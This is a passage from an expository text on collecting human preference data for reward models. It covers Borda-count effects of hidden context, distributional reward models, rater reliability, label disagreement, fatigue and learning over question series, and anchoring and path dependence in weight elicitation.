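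Standard reward model training ignores who gave each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects an answer but is missing from the training data "hidden context". This includes who the rater is, which instructions they followed and what day it was, as with the adviser whose favorite meeting place changed daily.

They prove that pooling across hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option. For example, suppose ten raters judge answers A, B and C. Six of them rank the answers A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If every rater compares every pair, the results are:

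| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.03 |
| B | 4 | – | 9 | 13 | 1.17 |
| C | 4 | 1 | – | 5 | 0 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but the reward model ranks B first. It predicts that raters will choose A over B 46% of the time, but they actually do so 60% of the time. This happens because training finds scores that make each answer's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. An answer with more total wins therefore gets a higher score, even if most raters prefer the answer ranked just below it.

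*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this as a known weakness of Borda voting, which can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head. In the example, including C changed the result. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have won six to four. Adding weak answers to a dataset can therefore change the order of the good ones.

Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If two of A's six supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 11 and A wins with 12. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who care about the result have an incentive to do this. A worker paid per judgment probably has little reason to do so, but an organized group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

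It is less obvious that A should win. The example comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who assign a value to each answer. A is worth 10 to its six supporters and nothing to the others. B is worth 3 to nine raters and 1 to the tenth, and C is worth 2 to everyone. On average A is worth 6 and B 2.8, so pooling picks the wrong answer. But suppose A were worth only 4 to its supporters and −10 to the other four. Every comparison would come out the same, but B would be much better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

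Counting every comparison equally, however strong the preference behind it, can hurt minorities with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The high-income students slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, while the students who need the grant lose a great deal if they never hear of it. Yet the researchers also caution that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

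Ordinary mistakes do less harm than hidden differences in context. If errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every option, pooling ranks the options by their average value. Pooling can get the order wrong when hidden context affects some options more than others, as it does with A.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn at random. Active query selection doesn't draw pairs at random, so the result may not be a Borda count either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless related answers and changes as developers collect data.

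### Scoring answers with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the distribution is a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The spread widens when raters disagree about an answer, and more data doesn't make it disappear.

They tested this on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't record which instruction each rater had followed. They calculated that differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined, with hidden context explaining the rest. The lower share for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the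 two instructions.

They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of the prompts. One version of the new model did so for 32% when it ranked answers by their average score, and for 13% when it ranked them by a very low score from each distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

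The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed answers. This is sensible when raters disagree about harm, but it would also count against answer A in the example, which six raters love and four rank last. A developer can use the spread to see where people disagree, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

### Choosing which rater to ask

If raters differ in reliability, a program can choose the rater along with the comparison. Liu and colleagues describe methods that score every combination of pair and rater by the information it should provide. With a weighted sum of features, and reliabilities that the developer already knows, one answer contributes

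β² · p(1 − p) · z·zᵀ

where z is the list of differences between the two answers' features and p is the probability that this rater prefers the first. On a very close pair, p is about 0.5 for everyone, so a rater with a β of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a β of 1. A developer could pay the first rater up to four times as much for that judgment.

On a clear pair, the less reliable rater can be the more useful one to ask. If the rewards differ by 2, the probability p of picking the better answer is 0.88 for the less reliable rater and 0.98 for the more reliable one, and the information from each choice, β²p(1 − p), is 0.105 and 0.071 respectively. A developer estimates the size of the difference from how often raters pick the worse answer, and the more reliable rater almost never does. This conclusion depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula being right about how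 errors decline as the difference grows.

Many of these methods assume that a rater is equally reliable on all subjects, but Liu and colleagues also describe one that accounts for the subject when it uses D-optimal design to select the pair and the rater.

All of them have the same problem with estimating β. If careful dissenters look unreliable, the program will send them fewer questions, and the reward model will reflect their views even less. Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide what they want to estimate, which could be an average over all raters, a separate reward for each group or person, or some compromise between them. The best rater to ask depends on that decision. If developers want a separate reward for each group, the dissenters may be the best people to ask.

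### Where disagreement comes from

Developers often discard pairs on which raters disagree because they assume those pairs are ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this assumption with their 33 students. They took 720 prompts from Anthropic's data, each with two answers, and had the students judge the answers in two formats. In one, the students chose the better answer and said how much better it was. In the other, the same students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5.

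The overlap between the most disputed pairs in the two formats was only 25%, and the correlation between the levels of disagreement was 0.2. If the pairs themselves were ambiguous, raters should have disagreed about the same ones in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of raters than on the items.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because only two students judged each item. Even a truly ambiguous pair will often get two matching answers by chance, so it would drop out of one of the lists. If the lists were unrelated, they would probably overlap by somewhat more than 10%, so the items seem to have had some influence.

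Comparing each student's ratings with the same student's direct choices shows the effect of the format more clearly. The preference implied by the ratings matched the direct choice in 60% of cases, which is about how often two different students' direct choices agreed. Many of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of cases the student's preference reversed between formats.

In the same data, discarding the most disputed pairs, about 13% of the total, raised students' agreement on the better answer from 0.40 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is automatic, because the researchers removed the pairs on which students disagreed most. Comparing each student's choices in one format with their ratings in the other is a more independent check. That agreement rose only from 0.50 to 0.56 when the researchers filtered out items disputed in either format.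 The filtered data may therefore not be much more accurate, even though students agree on them much more.

Extra judgments didn't settle the disputed pairs either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev combined the ratings with the direct choices, agreement on those pairs rose from strongly negative to about chance. They expect combining the two to help about as much as discarding the pairs.

### Working with answers that nobody can revise

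Developers often train on comparisons collected months or years earlier from people they can no longer contact, so they can use only some of these remedies.

| Remedy | Possible with stored answers? |
|---|---|
| Dropping or correcting answers | Yes, but the developer has to choose which ones |
| Asking the same person again | No |
| Using ties | Only if raters could declare them |
| Modeling errors with one formula for everyone | Yes |
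| Estimating each rater's reliability | Only if the data show who gave each answer |
| Giving each answer a range of scores | Yes |
| Training or selecting raters | Only for new comparisons |

Error models and ranges of scores are the safest choices because the developer doesn't have to guess which answers were mistakes. Having new raters judge the same pairs adds other people's opinions but doesn't show what the first rater meant.

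A developer who is still collecting answers can label each one with an anonymous rater number, which takes little effort, and repeat some pairs before the rater leaves. Judging one person's reliability takes many repeats. A rater who errs 5% of the time should give the same answer twice on about 90% of repeated pairs, and a rater who errs 20% of the time should do so on about 68%. Telling these two raters apart dependably takes roughly 25 repeated pairs, but a whole session of the *Artificial Hivemind* project has only 15 or 20 items. If people do only one short session, repeats can measure the reliability of the group but not of each rater.

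## Learning and fatigue over a series of questions

A rater's error rate can also change during a session. After two hours of questions, people may answer worse because they are tired, or better because they have learned how to do the task. Fatigue means a decline in the quality of a person's answers caused by answering earlier questions. To demonstrate it, researchers have to show both the decline and its cause.

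### Telling fatigue from boredom, learning and shortcuts

Most of the evidence comes from choice experiments, in which people choose between described options, such as two train journeys, several times in a row. Researchers let the amount of error depend on the position t of the question:

P(A preferred to B at question t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(t)·(v(A) − v(B))))

Here v is the value function. The scale, α(t), works like a rater's reliability β, but it describes a position in the series instead of a person. Researchers set it to 1 for the first question. If A is worth one point more than B, people choose A 73% of the time on that question. By question 16, they choose A 62% of the time if the scale has fallen to 0.5, or 82% if it has risen to 1.5.

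A falling scale points to fatigue only if each person gets the questions in a different random order. Otherwise the later questions may just be harder. Active query selection does not randomize the order, and it often moves towards closer pairs, which are harder to choose between.

Even with a random order, several things can change the scale.

| Cause | A home buyer at question 20 | Scale |
|---|---|---|
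| Fatigue | Tries to read the table but misses things | Falls |
| Boredom | Could read it properly but no longer bothers | Falls |
| Learning | Knows the layout and has worked out what matters | Rises |
| Shortcut | Looks only at the price | Rises or falls |
| Stopping early | Left after question 12 | Depends on who is still answering |

Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, consider fatigue and boredom impossible to separate in practice because both add error. Shortcuts are more deceptive because a buyer who looks only at the price answers very predictably, so the scale can rise while the answers give less information about what the buyer wants. Early stopping can also hide fatigue, since the late answers then come from the people who still have energy.

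Researchers can also look for contradictions. For example, a buyer might give up two marks for location to gain one for size, but later refuse to give up one mark for location to gain two for size. The second trade gives up less and gains more, so the answers conflict if only the differences in marks matter. *A Systematic Test for Identifying Inconsistency, Learning and Fatigue Effects* (Rezaei and Patterson, 2015) searched for such conflicts in three choice experiments. The results were similar to those from the scale, and the test also showed which questions were involved, though it can't show which of two conflicting answers was the mistake.

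Other researchers record response times or ask people how demanding the work was. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, includes ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. It measures how the work feels, but people can find a task exhausting and still do it well.

### Why decision makers stop after a few rounds

An interactive search often has two phases. In the learning phase, the decision maker finds out what is possible. A home buyer might ask for 95 square metres within five minutes of the station, discover that no such home exists, and change the request completely. In the decision phase, the buyer has found a promising type of home and makes small adjustments. Large changes in the answers are a good sign during the learning phase but worrying during the decision phase.

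Many people stop early. In the 1990 experiment, the students choosing washing machines and homes stopped after about two rounds, perhaps because of fatigue or loss aversion. If fatigue is the reason, answers should get worse before people stop. If it is loss aversion, people should continue longer when a method never requires them to give anything up.

An experiment with 164 economics and business students at the University of Malaga allows a rough test. Each student used one of three methods to look for a good compromise between economic, social and environmental goals. E-NAUTILUS starts from a poor option and improves every criterion at each step, so the person never has to accept a loss. In NIMBUS, the person says which criteria should improve and which may get worse. In the reference point method, the person names the level they want for each criterion.

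| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Stopped before the fourth round | None | About 45% | About 36% |
| Average time | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Said they stopped because they were satisfied | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Satisfaction with their own performance, out of 7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The E-NAUTILUS group spent the most time but found the process the least tiring. They rated their effort at 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for the reference point method. This result is more consistent with loss aversion than with fatigue. However, E-NAUTILUS sets the number of rounds at the start, and eight students gave that as their reason for stopping. The recorded times also include answering the questionnaire, and the experiment did not test whether anyone's answers got worse.

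Most students in all three groups said they stopped because they had found a satisfactory option. That may be the main explanation, although someone who dislikes losses would probably say the same. The NIMBUS group was the most satisfied with its own performance and also the most frustrated, so a demanding method doesn't necessarily leave people unhappy with the result.

### Up to sixteen choices in a row

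Fatigue would be a more convincing explanation for stopping after two rounds if people generally tired that quickly. Survey designers have long worried that they do, largely because of a 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly. Participants made as many as sixteen choices, and the scale fell significantly as they went on. Hess, Hensher and Daly later checked this result in five travel surveys that randomized the order of the questions. The table covers four of these surveys.

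| Survey | People | Choices each | Scale at the last question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll lanes in Atlanta, three samples | 1,563; 1,146; 1,110 | 8 | 1.00; 1.17; 1.23 |
| Rail travel in Britain | 397 | 15 | 1.61 |
| Travel time in Denmark, commuters and others | 472; 1,725 | Up to 8 | 1.21; 0.61 |
| Routes in Sydney, commuters and others | 237; 205 | 16 | 1.34; 1.09 |

Only the values 1.17, 1.23 and 0.61 differ significantly from 1. The fifth survey, of 304 commuters in another Australian city, also showed no decline over sixteen choices.

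Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the exception, the Danish non-commuters. Their scale dropped to 0.35 at the second question, too early for them to be tired, and then partly recovered. Hess and colleagues found that many of them had simply picked the option on the left in the first question, which made their answers easy to predict and so produced the high scale at the start.

Allowing the scale to vary hardly affected the surveys' main results. In the first Atlanta sample, the estimated value of an hour of travel time changed from $11.45 to $11.44. But in every other sample, the weights varied significantly from question to question. Much of this variation looked random. In the rail survey, though, people became more sensitive to time, cost and safety as they went on, perhaps because they were working out what mattered to them.

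Hess and colleagues suggest that the 1994 study came out differently because people kept seeing the same options. It gave each person nine options and asked about pairs of them until it could infer the complete ranking. Raters who compare the same four chatbot answers in all six pairs also see each answer repeatedly, and they may get bored sooner than one would expect from the number of questions.

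Results from other research are mixed. In several of the earlier experiments that Hess and colleagues review, people improved over the first six to ten questions, and in some of these their answers then became less reliable. In another, people who answered 17 questions made slightly more errors than those who answered five, while those who answered nine made fewer.

Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people about high-speed internet service, some by mail and some online. Only the online respondents gave worse answers as they went on. This might be because people can put a paper questionnaire aside and return to it later, or because different kinds of people answered in the two formats. Raters work online, so developers have reason to watch for the same decline, although the British rail survey was also online and showed none.

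None of this rules out fatigue among raters. The longest of the five travel surveys had sixteen short questions about times and prices, while some annotators have had to read and compare 450 pairs of chatbot answers.

### People who change and people who don't

Average performance can stay level if some people improve while others tire. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, therefore looked for different groups within one survey. They asked 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland to make sixteen choices about five rare kinds of fish in Lough Melvin. Each time, people could choose one of two conservation schemes, which they would pay for through tax, or choose to do nothing.

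The researchers divided the series into the first eight questions, the next four and the last four, because this division fitted the data best. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about 66% of people changed neither their weights nor their amount of error between these phases.

| Answers that differ from the middle phase | Weights change | Amount of error changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers only | 4.5% | 7.5% |
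| Late answers only | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Early and late answers | 11.1% | 9.4% |

Campbell and colleagues call an early difference "learning" and a late difference "fatigue", and conclude that most of the people who changed showed both. The label "fatigue" is doubtful because the direction of the late change in error depends on the model. Among people whose amount of error changed, the model estimated less error in the last four questions than in the middle, though very imprecisely. A simpler model that assumed the same pattern for everyone found slightly more error at the end. The study is therefore better evidence that people differ than that some of them tired.

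The late changes in weights look more like a shortcut. In the last four questions, the people concerned paid more attention to the cost, and on average the number of fish species saved no longer had a clear effect on their choices. The typical estimate of what people would pay to save one species was about €25 in the basic model and about €40 in the model that allowed for all the changes. Hess and colleagues had found almost no such effect, but they had not divided people into groups.

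### Labels that drift

There is still very little direct evidence about fatigue among raters in reward learning. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) gives the most direct figures, from people who compared outputs side by side. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour when they only chose the better output, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used a new format that also records hesitation. Each group had only five people, so one tired person could account for the difference. The researchers had also designed the new format themselves.

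The best measurements come from related work in which annotators label single texts. Beck's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes a task in which people decided whether statements were hateful or offensive. The more statements they had already labeled, the less likely they were to apply either label. The effect was statistically significant but small. The annotators may have paid less attention, or their standards may have shifted because they became used to offensive language or compared each statement with worse ones they had seen.

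A change from one day to the next can also look like gradual drift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a common rhetorical pattern in research papers annoyed them. One annotator labeled two batches on different days. The rate at which this annotator marked uses as annoying was flat within each batch but higher in the second, rising from 5.6% to 10.0% for the most recent papers. Over the whole series, the annotator therefore seemed to get more irritable. Fatigue within a session would have changed the rate within each batch.

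The largest measured decline comes from a study of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The length and language of the tweets didn't explain the fall, and neither did speed. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to less than nine by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high.

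Two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, which could mean that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Average runs grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But runs occur by chance too. If p is the share of each label, their average length in a random order is

1 / (1 − Σp²)

The final dataset was 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives 1.6. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for part of the increase. Annotators may also be more or less likely to repeat a label they have just used, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, and this can happen without fatigue.

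The time between the students' labels for the same tweet predicted agreement best.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| One minute to an hour | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, when the students spread the work over more days. The causes are hard to separate because the late tweets were also the ones with long gaps. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students who worked at the same time could still have talked. The data show that quality can fall badly over a long project, but not that the earlier labeling caused the decline.

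### Raters under strain

Ordinary fatigue adds random errors, which partly cancel out across many answers, but a shift in one direction does not cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful work could cause such a shift. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical advice.

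They calculate what would follow. If a fraction f of judgments comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises from p to

p + f·δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the odds more than triple when λ = 0.1. Hiring more raters who work under the same conditions would not reduce this effect.

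All these inputs are illustrative. The paper proposes an audit and does not measure any rater's state or any shift in preferences. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do different work. The most direct test of the idea would be to check whether raters' preferences change with their exposure to distressing material, but only the companies have the records this requires.

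The planned pilot study would not fill this gap. It would compare the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from successive stages of training. Tulu 3's developers used GPT-4o, another AI system, to provide preference ratings for newly generated answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that the pilot can only test their measures of style and cannot show that human raters caused any difference.

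### Practice items, short sessions and repeated items

Practice items have the best evidence behind them, since people often answer the first questions differently from later ones. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), annotators got faster over roughly their first 25 tweets, which suggests they were still learning the task, though it doesn't prove that their labels improved. It makes sense to leave such early answers out of the training data when raters will stay for weeks, but not when a session has only 15 or 20 items, because that much practice would take longer than the session itself.

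Short sessions are mostly a precaution. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, had annotators judge 200 comparisons and let them take breaks whenever they liked, so that tiredness would not affect the later judgments. This is sensible, but no good measurement shows how many comparisons people can judge before they need a break. Spreading the work over more days may do harm if annotators' standards shift from one day to the next, a problem that breaks within a day avoid. *SIPO* also randomized the order of the comparisons, which takes no extra work and keeps fatigue from affecting mainly one type of pair.

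Repeated items can reveal fatigue, though they don't reduce it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including a small number but don't say how many are enough. A developer could show some pairs twice near the start of a session and others twice near the end, then compare how often raters repeat their choice. Detecting a fall in that rate from 80% to 70% would take roughly 290 repeated pairs at each end, or three per rater with about 100 raters. The early and late pairs have to be equally difficult. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first made with a strong preference and only 58.6% of those made with a slight one, so a few more close pairs at the end would lower the rate and look like fatigue.

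Developers may be able to measure fatigue without asking new questions. If the pairs were in random order and the data include who gave each answer and when, developers can estimate the scale for each position in the session, as Hess and colleagues did.

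## Anchoring and the order of questions

Earlier questions can affect later answers even when nobody is tired. Anchoring is the tendency of a starting value or option to pull later judgments toward it. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes the classic experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman gave people a number from a wheel of fortune and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who got 10 answered 25% on average, and people who got 65 answered 45%.

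Suppose an estate agent shows a buyer a €450,000 villa before a terraced house, and the buyer then offers more for the house than they otherwise would have. This is an order effect, a change in answers caused by the sequence. Anchoring could explain it, but the buyer may also have learned from the villa's price that homes in this town cost more than they thought, in which case the higher offer is reasonable. Reference dependence would probably lower the offer, because the house's garden is smaller than the villa's and now feels like a loss. Experimenters rule out learning by using a starting number that carries no information, such as one chosen by spinning a wheel.

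The pull has two main explanations. People may start at the anchor and adjust until they reach the first value that seems plausible, which is usually too soon. Or the anchor may change what comes to mind. In a study by Mussweiler and Strack, people who were asked whether the average new car cost more or less than 40,000 marks named expensive makes such as BMW faster than cheap ones. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) similarly suggests that an anchor makes people think of the features it shares with the thing they are judging. If so, a text without numbers could also act as an anchor.

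### Whether anchors change preferences

An arbitrary number, such as one from a wheel of fortune, can influence people's guesses about facts they don't know. More surprisingly, it can also change what they will pay for familiar products. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy wine, chocolates and other items at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, under rules that made it best to answer honestly. Students with higher digits offered more.

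Later studies of anchoring had conflicting results. An experiment with 116 Swedish students found the effect for five of six products, while one with 78 American students found it for none of six. To find out why, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, varied whether the anchor number came from a social security number or a computer, and whether students thought they were taking part in a class activity or an experiment. Neither difference explained the conflict, and their own experiments showed strong anchoring. Pooling the studies confirmed the effect, with no sign that it came from journals publishing only positive results.

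The effect was larger when the anchors fell within the range of prices people would consider. Yoon and colleagues also mention field experiments with real payments in which anchoring was weak or absent. An experiment with one set of anchors is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

In the 2003 experiment, the students' valuations of different products still looked sensible relative to one another. An anchor that raises what a person would pay for each of two wines by the same amount doesn't change which one they prefer. Pairwise comparisons should therefore be less vulnerable to anchoring than the numerical questions used in many interactive methods.

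### Starting points in an interactive search

Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, tested whether the first option in a search acts as an anchor. People solved a production scheduling problem with three goals. They began from a plan the computer supplied when using the Zionts–Wallenius method, which proposes one trade after another, but could explore plans without a fixed start in a free search. The study measured how far people moved from their starting plan. The start had a significant effect in the Zionts–Wallenius method but not in the free search, and Buchanan and Corner suspect that the method's more rigid structure is responsible.

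This measure can make a good starting plan look like an anchor, since someone who begins near their favorite plan has no reason to move far. According to Rezaei and colleagues, the starting plan came from weights based on a ranking of the goals, so it may already have suited some people. Assigning people very different starting plans at random and comparing their final plans would be a cleaner test. Also, an effect that is statistically significant in one method but not in another may still be about the same size in both.

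Using several starting points is a sensible precaution anyway, and Korhonen and Wallenius recommended it in the same year. If a buyer starts one search from a small central flat and another from a large suburban house, and both end at the same home, the starting point probably made little difference. If they end at different homes, the buyer can compare the two directly.

### Weights that depend on the first score

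In some methods for eliciting weights, the first number is set in advance. In SMART, the decision maker gives the least important criterion 10 points and scores the others upward from there. In swing weighting, the decision maker imagines an option with the worst level on every criterion, picks the criterion they would most like to raise to its best level, and gives that improvement 100 points. They then give each of the other improvements 100 points or fewer. In both methods, a criterion's weight is its points divided by the total.

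Rezaei and colleagues give an example of one person using both methods. Here it is with the criteria of a home buyer:

| Criterion | SMART points | SMART weight | Swing points | Swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 70 | 0.52 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Size | 35 | 0.26 | 80 | 0.27 |
| Location | 20 | 0.15 | 70 | 0.23 |
| Garden | 10 | 0.07 | 50 | 0.17 |

The ranking is the same, but price has seven times the garden's weight under SMART and only twice its weight under swing weighting. If people stay too close to the first number, both methods should make the weights too equal. A criterion worth 100 points in SMART might get only 70, and one worth 20 in swing weighting might get 50.

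The best-worst method, which Rezaei invented, uses both ends. The decision maker states how many times as important the best (most important) criterion is as each of the others, and how many times as important each of the others is as the worst, on a scale from 1 to 9. The computer then finds the weights w that make the largest error ξ as small as possible:

|w(best) − a(best,j)·w(j)| ≤ ξ and |w(j) − a(j,worst)·w(worst)| ≤ ξ, for every criterion j

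Here the a's are the stated ratios, and the weights must add up to 1. Suppose a buyer says that price is twice as important as size and four times as important as location, and that size is three times as important as location. These answers conflict slightly.

| Answers used | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only comparisons with the best criterion | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Only comparisons with the worst criterion | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
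| Both | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Rezaei and colleagues had 146 students in Tehran use all three methods, in varying order, to weight four criteria for choosing among a bus, a rapid bus, a taxi and the metro. The three-way comparison includes only the 84 students who named the same most and least important criteria each time.

| Average weight | SMART | Swing | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important criterion | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.555 |
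| Second | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.144 |
| Least important criterion | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.061 |

The choice of method clearly affects the weights, and the starting score is a likely reason. But in SMART people rate how important each criterion is in general, while in swing weighting they rate the importance of a specific improvement, so some of the difference in weights may be legitimate.

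The researchers also conclude that the best-worst method is less biased, because its weights are the most spread out. They cite an earlier experiment in which Rezaei knew the correct answers, and both SMART and swing weighting overestimated the small weights and underestimated the large ones. But nobody knows the students' true weights, and the best-worst method may spread them too much. For example, if people use only whole numbers on its scale, the smallest step above "equally important" is "twice as important".

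Anchoring also affects exchange rates between criteria. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) collected trade-offs from 336 people. They found significant anchoring in the weights when only the most important or only the least important criterion was the reference, and less when both were.

### Suggesting a midpoint

An analyst can also anchor the shape of a value function. To find the curve for rent, the analyst looks for the midpoint, the rent at which the drop from the highest rent is worth as much to the person as the remaining drop to the lowest. The analyst usually suggests a figure and adjusts it until the person agrees.

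Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) varied the suggested figure in an earlier experiment, reported in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*. Their 320 participants, recruited online in six European countries, were choosing an apartment by its distance to work and its rent, which ranged from €700 to €1,500 a month. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups, four of which answered questions about two suggested midpoints before naming their own. The table gives the average midpoints on a scale from 0 (lowest rent or shortest distance) to 1 (highest rent or longest distance).

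| Group | Suggested rents | Midpoint for rent | Midpoint for distance | Value of the test apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €860, €1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| No suggestion | – | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | €860, €1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | €1,340, €860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | €1,340, €1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Over the full range of rents, the midpoints of the low and high groups are €56 apart, although the first suggestions were €480 apart. Statisticians would call this a medium-sized effect. An anchored person can pass the procedure's consistency check because the later points on the curve shift along with the first, even if another starting figure would have led to different answers.

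Sun and colleagues conclude that giving either no suggestion or two opposite ones reduces anchoring. Their results for rent support this. For distance, the groups given two opposite suggestions ended level with or slightly below the low group, and the overall difference among the five groups was just short of statistical significance.

The last column shows another problem. Before the suggestions, each participant had adjusted a test apartment until it was exactly as good as two others worth 0.5. Its value should therefore have been 0.5, but it was higher in every group, even the one without suggestions, so removing the anchor didn't make people's answers to the two kinds of question agree.

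### Even swaps and the path of questions

In the methods so far, the anchor was a number or a starting plan. In the even swaps method, which the manager Zoe used earlier to choose among job candidates, the order of the questions alone can change the result. In each step, the person changes an option on one criterion and says what change on another would exactly compensate for it. After enough swaps, one option is at least as good as the others on every criterion. The order of the swaps is called the path, and in theory every path leads to the same choice.

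One reason it may not is scale compatibility, people's tendency to give too much weight to the criterion they answer in. Suppose a buyer values a square metre at €2,000 and is choosing between flat A, with 60 square metres for €240,000, and flat B, with 80 square metres for €280,000. The two are equally good. But suppose the buyer gives double weight to whichever criterion they answer in.

- **Answering in euros:** the analyst asks how much more the buyer would pay for A if it had 80 square metres. The right answer is €40,000, but the buyer says €20,000. The enlarged A costs €260,000 and beats B.
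- **Answering in square metres:** the analyst asks how much larger A would have to be if it cost €280,000. The right answer is 20 square metres, but the buyer says 10. The dearer A has 70 square metres and loses to B.

The buyer makes the same mistake both times, but the question asked determines which flat is chosen. In an experiment, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016, *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*) found that different paths systematically led people to different choices. Random errors would not have favored particular options on particular paths. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen attribute the pattern to scale compatibility and loss aversion, whose effects added up over successive swaps.

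*Path Dependency in the Even Swaps Method*, a master's thesis from the same university, tested a simple remedy in which people thought about each trade from two reference points. Loss aversion then had no detectable effect, but similar instructions did not reduce scale compatibility.

### Letting biases cancel

If instructions don't remove a bias, the analyst can arrange the questions so that its effects cancel out. *Path Dependence in Operational Research* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) gives the example of a person who cares equally about three criteria but whose bias doubles the weight of one criterion in each comparison. The person says that the first criterion is twice as important as the second, and the second twice as important as the third, so the analyst derives weights in the ratio 4:2:1. If the analyst adds a question in which the same bias makes the third criterion seem twice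 as important as the first, the weights that best fit all three answers are 1:1:1, which is correct.

The three answers have a consistency ratio of 0.43, far above the limit of 0.1 usually accepted in the analytic hierarchy process. The two answers contained no conflict, yet they led to the wrong weights. An analyst who asks people to revise inconsistent answers may therefore remove a conflict that was correcting a bias.

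Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020), in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, propose four techniques for even swaps. In the flat example, they might work like this:

- **An imaginary reference option.** The buyer compares A and B with the same invented flat instead of with each other, so the bias affects both comparisons alike.
- **An extra criterion as the measuring stick.** If neither flat has a garden, the buyer can state every trade in square metres of garden. The bias then shrinks the advantages of both flats by the same factor.
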